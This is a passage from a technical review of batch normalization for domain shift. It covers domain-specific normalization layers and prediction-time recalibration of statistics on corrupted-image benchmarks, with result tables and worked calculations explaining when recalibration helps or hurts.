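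To isolate the effect of the layers, Chang and colleagues switched them on and off in each stage on VisDA-C:

| First stage | Second stage | Starting from MSTN (%) | Starting from CPUA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate | Shared | 71.1 | 69.4 |
| Shared | Separate | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Separate | Separate | 80.2 | 76.2 |

When both stages used shared normalization layers, training with pseudo-labels in the second stage lowered accuracy from 65.0 to 63.4 percent for MSTN and from 66.6 to 63.4 percent for CPUA. Using separate layers in either stage improved accuracy, and using them in both gave the best results.

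Chang and colleagues also fed the shared-layer networks one domain per batch, so the composition of the batches doesn't explain the difference. But those networks then trained with separate statistics and predicted with a blend, which is the problem described earlier. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from storing the right statistics, and some from the separate affine parameters. The ablation doesn't test separate statistics with shared affine parameters, so it can't distinguish the two effects.

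### Training and prediction must group data alike

Wu and Johnson tested these choices one by one in 2021, in the object detector RetinaNet. Its last part, the head, detects objects in five feature maps of different resolutions and applies the same convolutional weights to all five. The maps come from the same photographs, but their activations have different distributions, so the head's normalization layers in effect receive data from five domains.

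During training, the head can normalize the five maps together or each one separately. It can also store one set of statistics for prediction or five. Wu and Johnson tried the combinations and measured average precision (AP), a detection score out of 100:

| Statistics in training | Stored statistics | AP, shared affine parameters | AP, separate affine parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 39.1 | not tested |
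| Shared | Separate | 2.1 | not tested |
| Separate | Shared | 34.1 | 35.5 |
| Separate | Separate | 39.1 | 39.2 |

Shared and separate statistics work equally well as long as training and prediction use the same kind. When the statistics are consistent, separate affine parameters raise the score by 0.1. Applying a standard batch normalization layer to each map in turn produces the combination that scores 34.1, because the layer keeps one moving average for all five maps.

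A small calculation makes the collapse to 2.1 less surprising. Suppose a channel has means of 0 and 4 on two maps and a variance of 1 on each. The combined mean is 2 and the combined variance is 5. Shared normalization centers the first map at −0.89 and the second at 0.89, each with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the next layer's weights train on these values. Using separate statistics at prediction time centers both maps at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which removes the offset between them and more than doubles the spread within each map. The same happens at each normalization layer in the head.

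This result does not refute AdaBN, which also introduces domain-specific statistics after training, because the network is trained differently. In the usual AdaBN experiment, every training batch comes from a single source, so the weights train on activations normalized with that source's statistics. AdaBN then normalizes the target data with the target's statistics. Training and prediction both normalize one domain at a time, as in the combination that scored 39.1, although AdaBN's weights are never trained on the target.

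The experiment shows a limit on when AdaBN should work. If the training batches mix images from several cameras, the weights train on activations that still contain the differences between the cameras. Normalizing with statistics from a single new camera then removes an offset that the weights may rely on. The drop in performance should depend on how much the training domains differ, and feature maps of different resolutions are probably an extreme case.

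The AdaBN experiments provide only slight, inconclusive evidence for this limit. The loss on transfers to Amazon was a little larger with two source domains than with one. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing each training batch from a single session.

The shared-layer networks in Chang and colleagues' ablation correspond to the RetinaNet setup with separate statistics in training but shared stored statistics, which lowered the detector's score by about five points. Running AdaBN on the shared-layer networks after training would have shown how much of the gap in the ablation the stored statistics explain. The affine parameters may still matter more on VisDA-C than in RetinaNet, where all five feature maps have labels and come from the same images.

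### Weighted channels, hidden domains and federated training

TransNorm (2019) also uses the separate statistics to measure how far apart the two domains are in each channel. Its formula, reproduced in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020), divides the channel's mean by its spread in each domain and takes the difference between the two results. Channels with a smaller difference receive more weight. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Retinal Vessel Segmentation with Adversarial Learning* (2021) describes a similar layer that converts the distances into weights with a Student t-distribution. The weighting is based on the assumption that channels with similar statistics in both domains transfer better. This assumption can fail under label shift, because the layer would reduce the weight of channels that still work well.

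Separate branches also require a domain label for every image, which a collection gathered from the web may lack. Mancini and colleagues (2018) had the network discover hidden domains within the source and use them to align source and target. When the source domains are known, AutoDIAL's layer extends to several of them. *Learning to see across Domains and Modalities* (Carlucci, 2019) uses it to align the sources with one another and with the target.

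FedBN (2021) applies separate normalization layers to federated learning, in which several organizations train one network without pooling their data. Each organization trains on its own data, and a server averages the resulting weights. FedBN leaves the normalization layers out of the averaging, so each organization keeps its own statistics and affine parameters. Every batch comes from one organization, so FedBN meets the consistency requirement from the RetinaNet experiment. An organization that joins later with unlabeled data can compute its own statistics but has no affine parameters trained for it.

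### Separate layers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses separate layers, often to fit very different data into one network. Tareen and Yuan (2026), in *UNIFY*, trained a single network on five labeled datasets of digits, clothing and natural images. The datasets share the convolutional weights, while each has its own normalization layers and its own final classifier. For ResNet-34, accuracy with separate and shared normalization layers was:

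| Dataset | Separate layers (%) | Shared layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.53 | 91.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.84 | 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.12 | 92.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.32 | 71.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 67.67 | 46.19 |

The combined network takes up 86.71 MB, compared with 428.30 MB for five separate networks of similar accuracy. The separate layers and classifiers add only 0.61 percent more parameters. Tareen and Yuan drew each training batch from one dataset. If they did the same for the networks with shared layers, those networks again trained with separate statistics for each dataset but predicted with a blend, which here combined statistics from handwritten digits and color photographs. Part of the 21-point loss on Tiny-ImageNet could then come from the stored statistics rather than a failure to learn.

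Separate statistics are useful only when the inputs differ in distribution. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) covers networks that perform several tasks on the same images. Because the input distribution is the same for every task, the paper's method shares the normalization step across tasks and gives each task only its own channel scaling.

Two other studies apply the idea to unlabeled targets. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses separate statistics and affine parameters for source and target in a convolutional network that classifies data from quantum systems, much as Chang and colleagues did for photographs. *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) is closer to AdaBN and uses target samples to adjust the statistics while the source model trains.

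A network with one branch per domain has no branch for a domain that first appears after training. *Improving the generalization of gait recognition with limited datasets* (2025), on identifying people by how they walk, passes data from a new source through the branches of all $n$ training datasets and averages the outputs:

$$\mathrm{BN}_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{BN}_k(x)$$

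Averaging the branches' outputs can give a different result from averaging their stored statistics. Suppose one branch has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the other has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and both have $\gamma$ set to 1 and $\beta$ set to 0. An activation of 4 becomes 4 in the first branch and 1 in the second, so the average output is 2.5. Averaging the statistics first gives a mean of 1, a variance of 2.5 and an output of 1.9. Neither calculation uses data from the new domain, so both rely on a guess that it lies somewhere between the old ones.

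*Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) replaces the equal weights with estimated ones. Its network learns one domain after another and stores a mean and variance per channel for each in a bank. For a new image, it estimates the probability of each stored domain and uses these probabilities as weights to mix the stored statistics. This depends on recognizing the domain correctly, so when the stored statistics cannot separate the domains, always using the bank can give lower accuracy than the continual-learning method without it.

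A deployment batch may also contain several unknown domains. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) divides such a batch into groups with similar features and normalizes each group with its own statistics. Smaller groups contain fewer classes, which can bias their means and variances, so the method corrects them with statistics from the pretrained network.

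## Statistics from the batch being predicted, and the gains on ImageNet-C (2020)

Networks with domain-specific layers need target data during training. In 2020, three groups returned to changing only the statistics of an already trained network, and tested this on images corrupted by noise, blur, weather and compression. AdaBN used the whole target set, but these groups found that a few dozen images with the same kind of corruption give most of the benefit. A network can therefore recompute its statistics from the batch it is about to classify.

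### Three procedures

In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) noted that large prediction services already group their inputs into batches to use the hardware more efficiently. A service that receives thousands of images per second therefore has a small sample of current data for some milliseconds before it must answer. In their method, prediction-time batch normalization, each layer normalizes the current batch with that batch's statistics, as it does during training.

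Schneider and colleagues varied the size of the batch. They divided the 50,000 ImageNet-C images with a given corruption and severity into batches of $n$, and let the network use a whole batch for its predictions. They proposed three scenarios:

- $n = 1$, the benchmark's usual setting, in which the network sees each image alone
- $n = 8$, or partial adaptation
- $n = 50{,}000$, or full adaptation, which amounts to AdaBN

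Eight images give noisy estimates, so the partial scenario used a blend of the target statistics and the stored ones, with the weighting chosen on the four corruptions that the benchmark reserves for tuning. The full scenario used target statistics alone. A running average over small batches, or even over single images, came close to the full result.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, drew 32 random images for each corruption and severity, computed the statistics once, and used those statistics for the rest of the set. They suggested that a car could do the same by capturing a few images after the weather changes. Their statistics come from the same conditions as the images being classified, but not necessarily from the same batch.

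Prediction-time batch normalization takes only a few lines of code. In PyTorch, the user puts the network in evaluation mode, then switches only the normalization layers back to training mode. Schneider and colleagues warn users to shuffle the images first. ImageNet-C has 50 images per class, so if the files are in class order, a batch of 32 may contain only one class.

### Results on ImageNet-C

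Schneider and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and several networks whose training already aimed at robustness. Stylized ImageNet training uses pictures repainted in the style of artworks. AugMix mixes randomly altered versions of each training image and rewards consistent predictions, while DeepAugment distorts training images with another neural network. Their mean corruption errors (lower is better) were:

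| Network | Stored statistics | Partial, $n=8$ | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

The results in the full column use all 50,000 images for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 4,096 for the others, a difference that hardly matters at these sizes. For the ordinary network, accuracy rose from 39.2 to 50.7 percent. Its accuracy on clean images is about 76 percent, so recalibration recovered a little under a third of the accuracy lost to the corruptions. Recalibration lowered the error on each of the 15 corruptions for both this network and the AugMix one.

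The benefits of AugMix and recalibration are almost additive. AugMix lowers the mCE by 11.4 points when both networks use stored statistics, and by 11.2 points when both recalibrate. Stylized ImageNet training lowers it by 7.4 points with stored statistics but by only 2.7 points with recalibration. Recalibration apparently provides much of the same benefit as that training, without extra training.

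To check that the effect wasn't specific to ResNet-50, they recalibrated 25 ImageNet networks from a public library on batches of 2,000 images. Every architecture family improved, often by about 10 points.

The other groups found gains of similar size. Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.28 with a ResNet-50 and batches of 100. They trained their own network and tested on all 19 corruptions, including the four meant for tuning, so the two-point difference from 62.2 is little evidence of a difference between the methods. Benz and colleagues used the same public ResNet-50 as Schneider's group and got an mCE of 64.9 with 32 images. Recomputing the statistics raised that network's accuracy from 39.2 to 48.7 percent, and raised the accuracy of a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 58.1 to 63.3 percent.

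Benz and colleagues also tested networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny image changes designed to make it fail. With stored statistics, two such ResNet-50s reached accuracies of 31.1 and 23.8 percent on ImageNet-C, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50. Recalibration raised these to 46.9 and 38.1 percent. The networks could evidently still extract useful information from corrupted images, but couldn't use much of it with the stored statistics. Recalibrating on adversarial images, however, made the networks easier to fool.

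### Networks with very large training sets

The gains disappeared for networks that had seen far more images. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101, some of which trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images before ImageNet:

| Network | Stored statistics (mCE) | Recalibrated (mCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller version, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| Smaller version, Instagram first | 51.7 | 51.6 |
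| Larger version, Instagram first | 45.7 | 47.3 |

Nado and colleagues saw a similar loss with Noisy Student, a network trained with 300 million extra images. They suspect that those images already include many that resemble the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics suit ImageNet-C better than those from a small batch. The weights may also have become less sensitive to corruption. Neither group distinguished between these two explanations.

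Training data may not be the only factor. Among SimCLRv2 networks, which first learn from unlabeled images, recalibration lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 72.4 to 68.0 but raised that of a ResNet-152 from 63.7 to 64.2. These exceptions conflict with Schneider and colleagues' advice to use recalibration whenever a vision system is likely to encounter unfamiliar data. With a heavily pretrained network, it is safer to compare both sets of statistics on labeled examples first.

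### How many images are enough

With target statistics alone, Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images to beat the unadapted ResNet-50, and the curve flattened after 16 to 32. They give exact values for a nearly identical setting, in which the stored statistics count for just one image in the blend (prior strength $N=1$):

| Images in the batch | mCE | Share of the full 14.5-point gain |
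|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.1 | none (worse than 76.7) |
| 8 | 71.6 | 35% |
| 16 | 66.8 | 68% |
| 32 | 64.5 | 84% |
| 64 | 63.3 | 92% |
| 512 | 62.4 | 99% |

The curve's shape roughly matches sampling theory. If images are independent, the typical error in an estimated mean shrinks with the square root of their number, so going from 8 to 32 images halves the error, and going to 128 halves it again. A small batch also has an unusual mix of objects, and the statistics change from batch to batch. With four images, these errors do more harm than keeping the outdated statistics would.

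The break-even point should therefore depend on how badly the stored statistics fit. Benz and colleagues found that two images were enough to improve a small network on noisy pictures, where its accuracy had dropped severely. Their gains stopped growing at about 32 images. Nado and colleagues recommend somewhat larger batches, and their results on ImageNet-C leveled off between 100 and 250 images.

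### CIFAR: large average gains, and some losses

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs, 32 pixels wide, in 10 and 100 classes. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the ImageNet-C corruptions to their test images. Benz and colleagues recalibrated on 32 images and measured average accuracy, in percent:

| Network | CIFAR-10-C, stored | CIFAR-10-C, recalibrated | CIFAR-100-C, stored | CIFAR-100-C, recalibrated |
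|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 38.9 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-56 | 70.7 | 81.4 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| VGG-19 | 72.9 | 81.0 | 45.3 | 51.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 78.4 | 86.8 | 53.0 | 65.3 |
| DenseNet | 76.7 | 87.6 | 52.9 | 65.8 |

All the averages improved, but the results for individual corruptions were mixed. For ResNet-20, the smallest network, they also estimated how much accuracy was there to regain, by training a separate copy on each corruption. At the middle severity, accuracy in percent was:

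| Corruption | Stored | Recalibrated | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.2 | 62.5 | 87.6 |
| Motion blur | 65.9 | 75.6 | 90.4 |
| Contrast | 80.6 | 80.6 | 91.6 |
| JPEG compression | 76.1 | 68.8 | 86.4 |
| Snow | 76.7 | 70.4 | 90.0 |
| Brightness | 90.4 | 82.6 | 91.6 |

On Gaussian noise, recalibration closed about half the gap between the unadapted network and the one trained on noise. On brightness, recalibration lost eight points when there was only about one to regain. Replacing good statistics with estimates from 32 images hurts performance, and the effect is visible wherever the corruption has done little harm.

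Recalibration can help with brightness changes and JPEG compression. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that adapt during use, collects published results for a larger network, WideResNet-28, at the highest severity. In these results, recalibration lowered the error on all 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, including brightness (from 9.3 to 8.4 percent) and JPEG compression (from 30.3 to 27.3 percent). These experiments usually use batches of 200, which give steadier estimates, and the stronger corruptions leave more accuracy to recover.

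### Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest one is its confidence. Corruptions tend to make a network wrong more often without lowering its confidence to match. This matters if a system passes uncertain cases to a person, because nobody checks the confident mistakes.

Nado and colleagues used two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $M$ predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

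$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i \frac{M_i}{M}\,\big|\text{acc}_i-\text{conf}_i\big|$$

where $M_i$ is the number of predictions in bin $i$. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right, and makes 40 with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right. The first bin is overconfident by 15 points and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

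$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_c \big(p_{j,c}-y_{j,c}\big)^2$$

If a network gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox, the score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If the picture showed a cat instead, the score would be 1.14. Lower is better for both measures.

A useless classifier can have a perfect ECE. With ten equally common classes, a network that always gives every class a probability of 0.1 is right 10 percent of the time with 10 percent confidence, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.9, far from the ideal of zero. But the Brier score also improves with accuracy, so a lower value does not necessarily mean that the network is better calibrated.

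On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, recalibration improved both measures for a single network, and the advantage grew with corruption severity. On ImageNet-C, the recalibrated ResNet-50 was slightly less confident than the unadapted one and was right more often at a given level of confidence. It also did better than temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides class scores by a constant chosen on labeled source data. Nado and colleagues suggest that dividing by the batch's standard deviation acts like a temperature that adjusts to each batch.

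The results were less clear for ensembles, which here average the predictions of ten networks. On CIFAR-10-C, a recalibrated ensemble was almost unaffected by the level of corruption. On ImageNet-C, it had the best accuracy and Brier score of all, but its ECE was worse than that of the same ensemble with stored statistics. Nado and colleagues attribute this to the choice of bins. It may also be a real effect, since averaging and recalibration both lower confidence and together could make the ensemble underconfident.

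On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of ordinary photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, recalibration improved a single ResNet-50's ECE from 0.085 to 0.065, but accuracy fell from 62.0 to 58.3 percent and the Brier score worsened by 6 percent. For the ensemble, all three measures worsened. An improvement in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that recalibration has helped.

### Advertising data

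Nado and colleagues also tested non-image data from the Criteo dataset, which records online advertisements and whether people clicked on them. Their network turned each categorical feature into a list of numbers, joined the lists, and passed them through one batch-normalization layer and three ordinary layers. To simulate a shift, they replaced features with random values, with probabilities from 5 to 95 percent.

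They measured the Brier score and the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. Both got worse as more features were randomized, but more slowly with recalibration on batches of 500. New statistics cannot restore the information in a randomized feature, and may only keep its unusual values from disturbing the rest of the network. Real changes in an advertising market, such as new products or users, could look quite different from this randomization.

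### Whether to report adapted scores

Schneider and colleagues wanted all future work on ImageNet-C to report adapted scores alongside the usual single-image ones. Their table supports this, because recalibration changes the ranking. With stored statistics, a ResNet-50 trained on noise chosen to make it misclassify images has an mCE of 63.4, better than AugMix's 65.3. After recalibration, AugMix is better, with 51.0 against 53.6. The adapted scores are the right basis for choosing a model for a factory whose cameras gather dust over weeks, but only the unadapted scores apply to an app that receives one photograph from each user.

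Nado and colleagues described their 60.28 as the best result they knew of for a model without extra data augmentation or changes to training, but this score is not directly comparable with scores from networks that classify each image alone, because the systems have different information. A recalibrated ordinary ResNet-50, at 62.2, also beats AugMix with stored statistics, but this does not make ordinary training the better choice, since AugMix can be recalibrated too.

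The adapted score also depends on how the benchmark arranges its images. Each batch has one corruption at one severity, so the method in effect uses information about which images belong together. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities into one set, ResNet-50's error was 61.1 percent with stored statistics and 60.9 percent with recomputed ones, so almost none of the gain remained. Nado and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics still improved calibration when they mixed up to 19 corruptions, though by less than with a single one. An adapted score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the batch size and what the batches contain.

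### Recalibration as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually treat recalibration as the simplest of many methods for adapting a network during use. Tent, for example, normalizes with the statistics of the current batch and also trains the affine parameters to make predictions more confident. Maharana and colleagues list plain recalibration, Tent and newer methods side by side. Their figures are error rates in percent at the highest severity, and the last column gives the share of the best method's gain that recalibration achieves alone:

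| Benchmark | Stored statistics | Recalibration | Tent | Best convolutional result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.5 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 13.9 | 78% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.5 | 35.8 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 59% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 54.8 | 62% |

More than half of the gain on each benchmark thus comes from recalibration, which needs no training. The best of the newer methods, RMT, removes about a third of the errors that remain after recalibration on CIFAR-10-C and about a sixth on ImageNet-C. It trains the network to match the predictions of a slowly changing average of its earlier versions, which takes more memory and computation than recalibration.

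These percentages are approximate because Maharana and colleagues compiled the numbers from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. The protocol also favors adaptation in general because it uses large random batches, strong corruptions and a fixed list of classes. Maharana and colleagues caution against using the results to judge how well a method would adapt in real use.

Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, ran such a comparison on speech. They turned recordings of spoken words into spectrograms, which are images of how the pitches in a sound change over time, and classified them with a ResNet-50. They then added the noise of an exercise bike at a tenth of the speech's power. Error rates, in percent, were:

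| Test recordings | Stored statistics | Recalibration | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits) | 69.4 | 15.6 | 12.4 |
| SpeechCommands, random split | 33.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 |
| SpeechCommands, standard split | 57.5 | 83.9 | 79.2 |

On AudioMNIST, recalibration alone gives 94 percent of Tent's gain. On the random split of SpeechCommands, a collection of 30 spoken words, it gives about half. On the standard split, both methods make performance much worse.

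Shao and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the training and test recordings. The noise itself is an unlikely cause, since recalibration failed on the standard split with every kind of noise they tried, including faint random noise. Another possible cause is the order of the files. If the standard test set lists its recordings word by word, each batch would have a severe label shift, which a random split could avoid by mixing the words. Shuffling the standard test set and running recalibration again would show whether file order is the cause.

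## Why correcting means and variances repairs many corruptions

Recalibration can only rescale and shift each channel, yet it reduced the error of an ordinary ResNet-50 on all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. It helps with a change in contrast because that corruption itself rescales and shifts the activations. Noise and blur also destroy information, so recalibration can repair only part of the damage.

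### Lower contrast

A change in contrast and brightness replaces every pixel value $x$ with $ax+b$. A filter in the first convolutional layer multiplies nearby pixels by its weights $k_j$ and adds the results. If its output on the original image is $z$ and its weights add up to $K$, its output on the changed image is

$$\sum_j k_j(ax_j+b) = az+bK$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all target images, the channel's mean goes from $\mu$ to $a\mu+bK$ and its standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $a\sigma$. Normalizing with the target statistics then gives

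$$\frac{az+bK-(a\mu+bK)}{a\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This is the value the stored statistics produced on the original image, so later layers receive the same input as before and the network makes the same prediction.

A filter with weights 1, 1 and −1 applied to pixels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 outputs 1.2. If the channel's mean and standard deviation are both 0.4, the normalized value is 2. If a corruption halves every pixel value and adds 0.25, the output becomes 0.85, the channel's mean becomes 0.45 and its standard deviation becomes 0.2. Normalizing the new output with the stored statistics gives about 1.13, but using the target statistics restores the value of 2.

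Real images depart from this in several ways. The constant $\epsilon$ matters if the contrast is so low that the channel's variance is almost zero. Clipping cuts off pixel values outside the allowed range. Many networks pad the image's borders with zeros, which don't change with the contrast, so outputs near the border shift by a different amount than outputs elsewhere. If software reduces each image's contrast around that image's own average brightness, $b$ differs between images and a single correction can't fit them all.

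Burns and Steinhardt (2021) state in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* that recalibration exactly reverses a shift that changes a channel's activations by the same $a$ and $b$ for every image and grid position.

### Added noise

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and independent noise adds a variance of 3. The total variance is 4, so normalizing with the target statistics divides every activation by 2. This restores a variance of 1 but halves the signal's amplitude. The signal still accounts for a quarter of the variance and the noise for three quarters.

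Recalibration can still help, because the next layers respond to the size of the activations. Suppose the layer has an offset $\beta$ of −2 followed by a ReLU, so that only normalized activations above 2 pass. If signal and noise both follow bell curves, the results are:

| Images and statistics | Share of all activations that pass | Chance that a strong feature passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, stored | 2.3% | 100% |
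| Noisy, stored | 15.9% | 72% |
| Noisy, target | 2.3% | 28% |

The strong feature is one whose activation would be 3 on a clean image. With the stored statistics, the next layer receives seven times as many active positions as it did in training. Random errors at single positions partly cancel when the next filter adds them up, but this overall excess does not. The target statistics remove the excess but cause the network to miss more real features. Whether this improves the final prediction depends on the rest of the network and has to be tested by experiment.

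Burns and Steinhardt also derive a limit on the error that remains when a shift is only roughly of the form $ax+b$. They add a random error with a mean of zero and a size of at most $r$. For a channel with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an error uncorrelated with the signal, the recalibrated activation $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{x}-x|\le 2|x|\delta+\frac{r}{a}(1+2\delta), \qquad \delta=\frac{r}{a\sigma}<1$$

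With $\sigma=1$, $a=1$ and $r=0.1$, an activation of 1 ends up within 0.32 of its original value. If the shift also halves the contrast ($a=0.5$), the limit rises to 0.68, because recalibration amplifies the error along with the signal. The noise in the example above is too strong for the theorem to apply.

### Exchanging the statistics

Wu and Johnson tested the effect of the statistics directly by evaluating one ResNet-50 with statistics from different sets of images. They used three corruptions at medium severity, computed the statistics on 1,000 images of each, and measured the error on the rest.

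| Images classified | Source of the statistics | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | Clean images | 40.8 |
| Low contrast | Low-contrast images | 33.1 |
| Gaussian noise | Clean images | 64.4 |
| Gaussian noise | Noisy images | 52.5 |
| JPEG compression | Clean images | 40.4 |
| JPEG compression | Compressed images | 36.7 |
| Clean | Clean images | 23.4 |
| Clean | Low-contrast images | 39.7 |

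Relative to the 23.4 percent error on clean images, recalibration recovered 44 percent of the lost accuracy on low contrast, 29 percent on noise and 22 percent on JPEG compression. The algebra predicts that contrast would recover the most, but the recovery would be nearly complete if low contrast were purely $ax+b$. Besides the exceptions above, rounding may contribute to the shortfall, because saving a low-contrast image erases fine differences in brightness that rescaling can't restore.

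The last row gives the clearest evidence that mismatched statistics alone cause errors. The images are undamaged and the weights are the same, yet the error rises by 16 points.

Schneider and colleagues ran this reverse test on more corruptions, recalibrating a ResNet-50 on corrupted images and then testing it on clean ones. Its average error was 43.7 percent with statistics from the weather corruptions, 46.2 percent with digital ones, 57.1 percent with blur and 93.6 percent with noise. With its stored statistics, which came from clean images, the same network misclassified 73.3 percent of the noisy images. The noise statistics therefore harmed accuracy on clean images more than noise harmed the original network. This is probably because noise inflates the standard deviations, so dividing by them makes a clean signal much too small.

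Schneider and colleagues conclude from the gains on corrupted images that the features a network relies on are still present in them. If the corruptions had destroyed those features, new statistics could not have helped. The gains support this conclusion only for the part of the accuracy that recalibration recovers. Some of the remaining loss occurs because the weights do not suit the corrupted images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Benz and colleagues, a small network trained on images with Gaussian noise was far more accurate on noisy images than a recalibrated one. The noisy images therefore contained useful information that the original weights could not extract, even with suitable statistics.

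### Activations outside the training range

Nado and colleagues propose that corruption pushes activations outside their training range, to values the network's later layers were never trained to handle. They plotted the activations of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version. With the stored statistics, many activations on corrupted images fell outside the training range. Recomputing the statistics on corrupted images brought these activations back into that range.

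They also fitted Gaussians to the activations of the last hidden layer and measured the divergence between training and test images. Larger divergences went with worse Brier scores. After the batch-normalization statistics were recomputed, the divergences were close to zero and the Brier scores were lower. The corrected activations mostly fell where the network's predictions are uncertain rather than where it is confidently wrong, which fits the improvement in calibration on corrupted images.

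The link between divergence and performance is weaker evidence than the results of exchanging the statistics. Stronger corruption shifts the activations further and also destroys more of the image, so divergence would rise and performance would fall even if the shift did no harm. Recalibration also reduces the divergence almost by design, as in the AdaBN experiments.

Corruption changed more than the means and variances. Nado and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the last hidden layer, which also include the correlations between channels. Recalibration moved these matrices closer to their training values but did not fully restore them. It doesn't change the correlations within a layer, but it can change those in later layers because the next filters combine the channels in different proportions. This may explain why the match improved. Nado and colleagues suggest that the remaining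 mismatch is why the network is less confident on corrupted images than on clean ones.

### A distance that tracks error

Schneider and colleagues measured how far the statistics move with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For a bell curve, divided by the source standard deviation, it is

$$W=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\mu_t-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}-1\right)^2}$$

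The noise example has a distance of 1, because the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation doubles. A corruption that doubled every activation would have the same distance, but recalibration would reverse it completely. The distance therefore measures the size of the mismatch but not how much of the damage recalibration can repair.

They calculated the distance for all 19 corruptions at five severities, averaged it over the layers of a ResNet-50, and compared it with the network's error. The relation was close to a straight line within each family of corruptions. For each family, they fitted a line to the one corruption that the benchmark reserves for tuning, then predicted the error on the family's test corruptions:

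| Family | Average miss, stored (points) | Average miss, recalibrated (points) | Slope, stored | Slope, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5.8 | 4.1 | 24.7 | 18.1 |
| Digital | 7.0 | 4.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| Weather | 11.2 | 7.8 | 25.8 | 17.8 |
| Blur | 11.0 | 5.7 | 37.6 | 42.7 |

The slope is the rise in error, in percentage points, per unit of distance. It differs between corruption families, so the same distance corresponds to more errors for blur than for noise. An operator could still use the method to estimate a network's error on a new kind of noise without labels for that noise, but would need labeled examples of a similar corruption to fit the line.

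After recalibration, the slope of error against the original distance fell by only about a quarter for noise and a little over a third for digital corruptions, and it rose for blur. If the mismatch in means and variances caused all the errors, removing it would have left the error unrelated to that distance. Much of the relation must therefore come from damage that grows with the distance and that new statistics can't repair. Each slope comes from just five points for one corruption, so its exact value is uncertain.

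### Errors that build up through the layers

Small mismatches can compound into a large one over many layers. If each of 20 layers made its activations 10 percent too wide, and the errors multiplied, the final activations would be 6.7 times too wide. Recalibration interrupts this compounding because each layer normalizes with the statistics of the target activations it receives and passes on values with the expected mean and variance.

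Huang and colleagues saw such a buildup in a digit-recognition experiment. They used the same 10,000 images for training and testing, so the only mismatch came from the moving averages lagging behind the changing weights. During the first 30 passes over the data, the errors in the stored statistics tended to be larger in deeper layers. These errors vanished later, when the averages caught up.

Huang and colleagues then replaced every second batch-normalization layer with group normalization, which normalizes each image with its own statistics and stores none. The errors in the remaining batch-normalization layers shrank and no longer grew with depth. This is good evidence that errors in early layers had caused part of the error in later ones.

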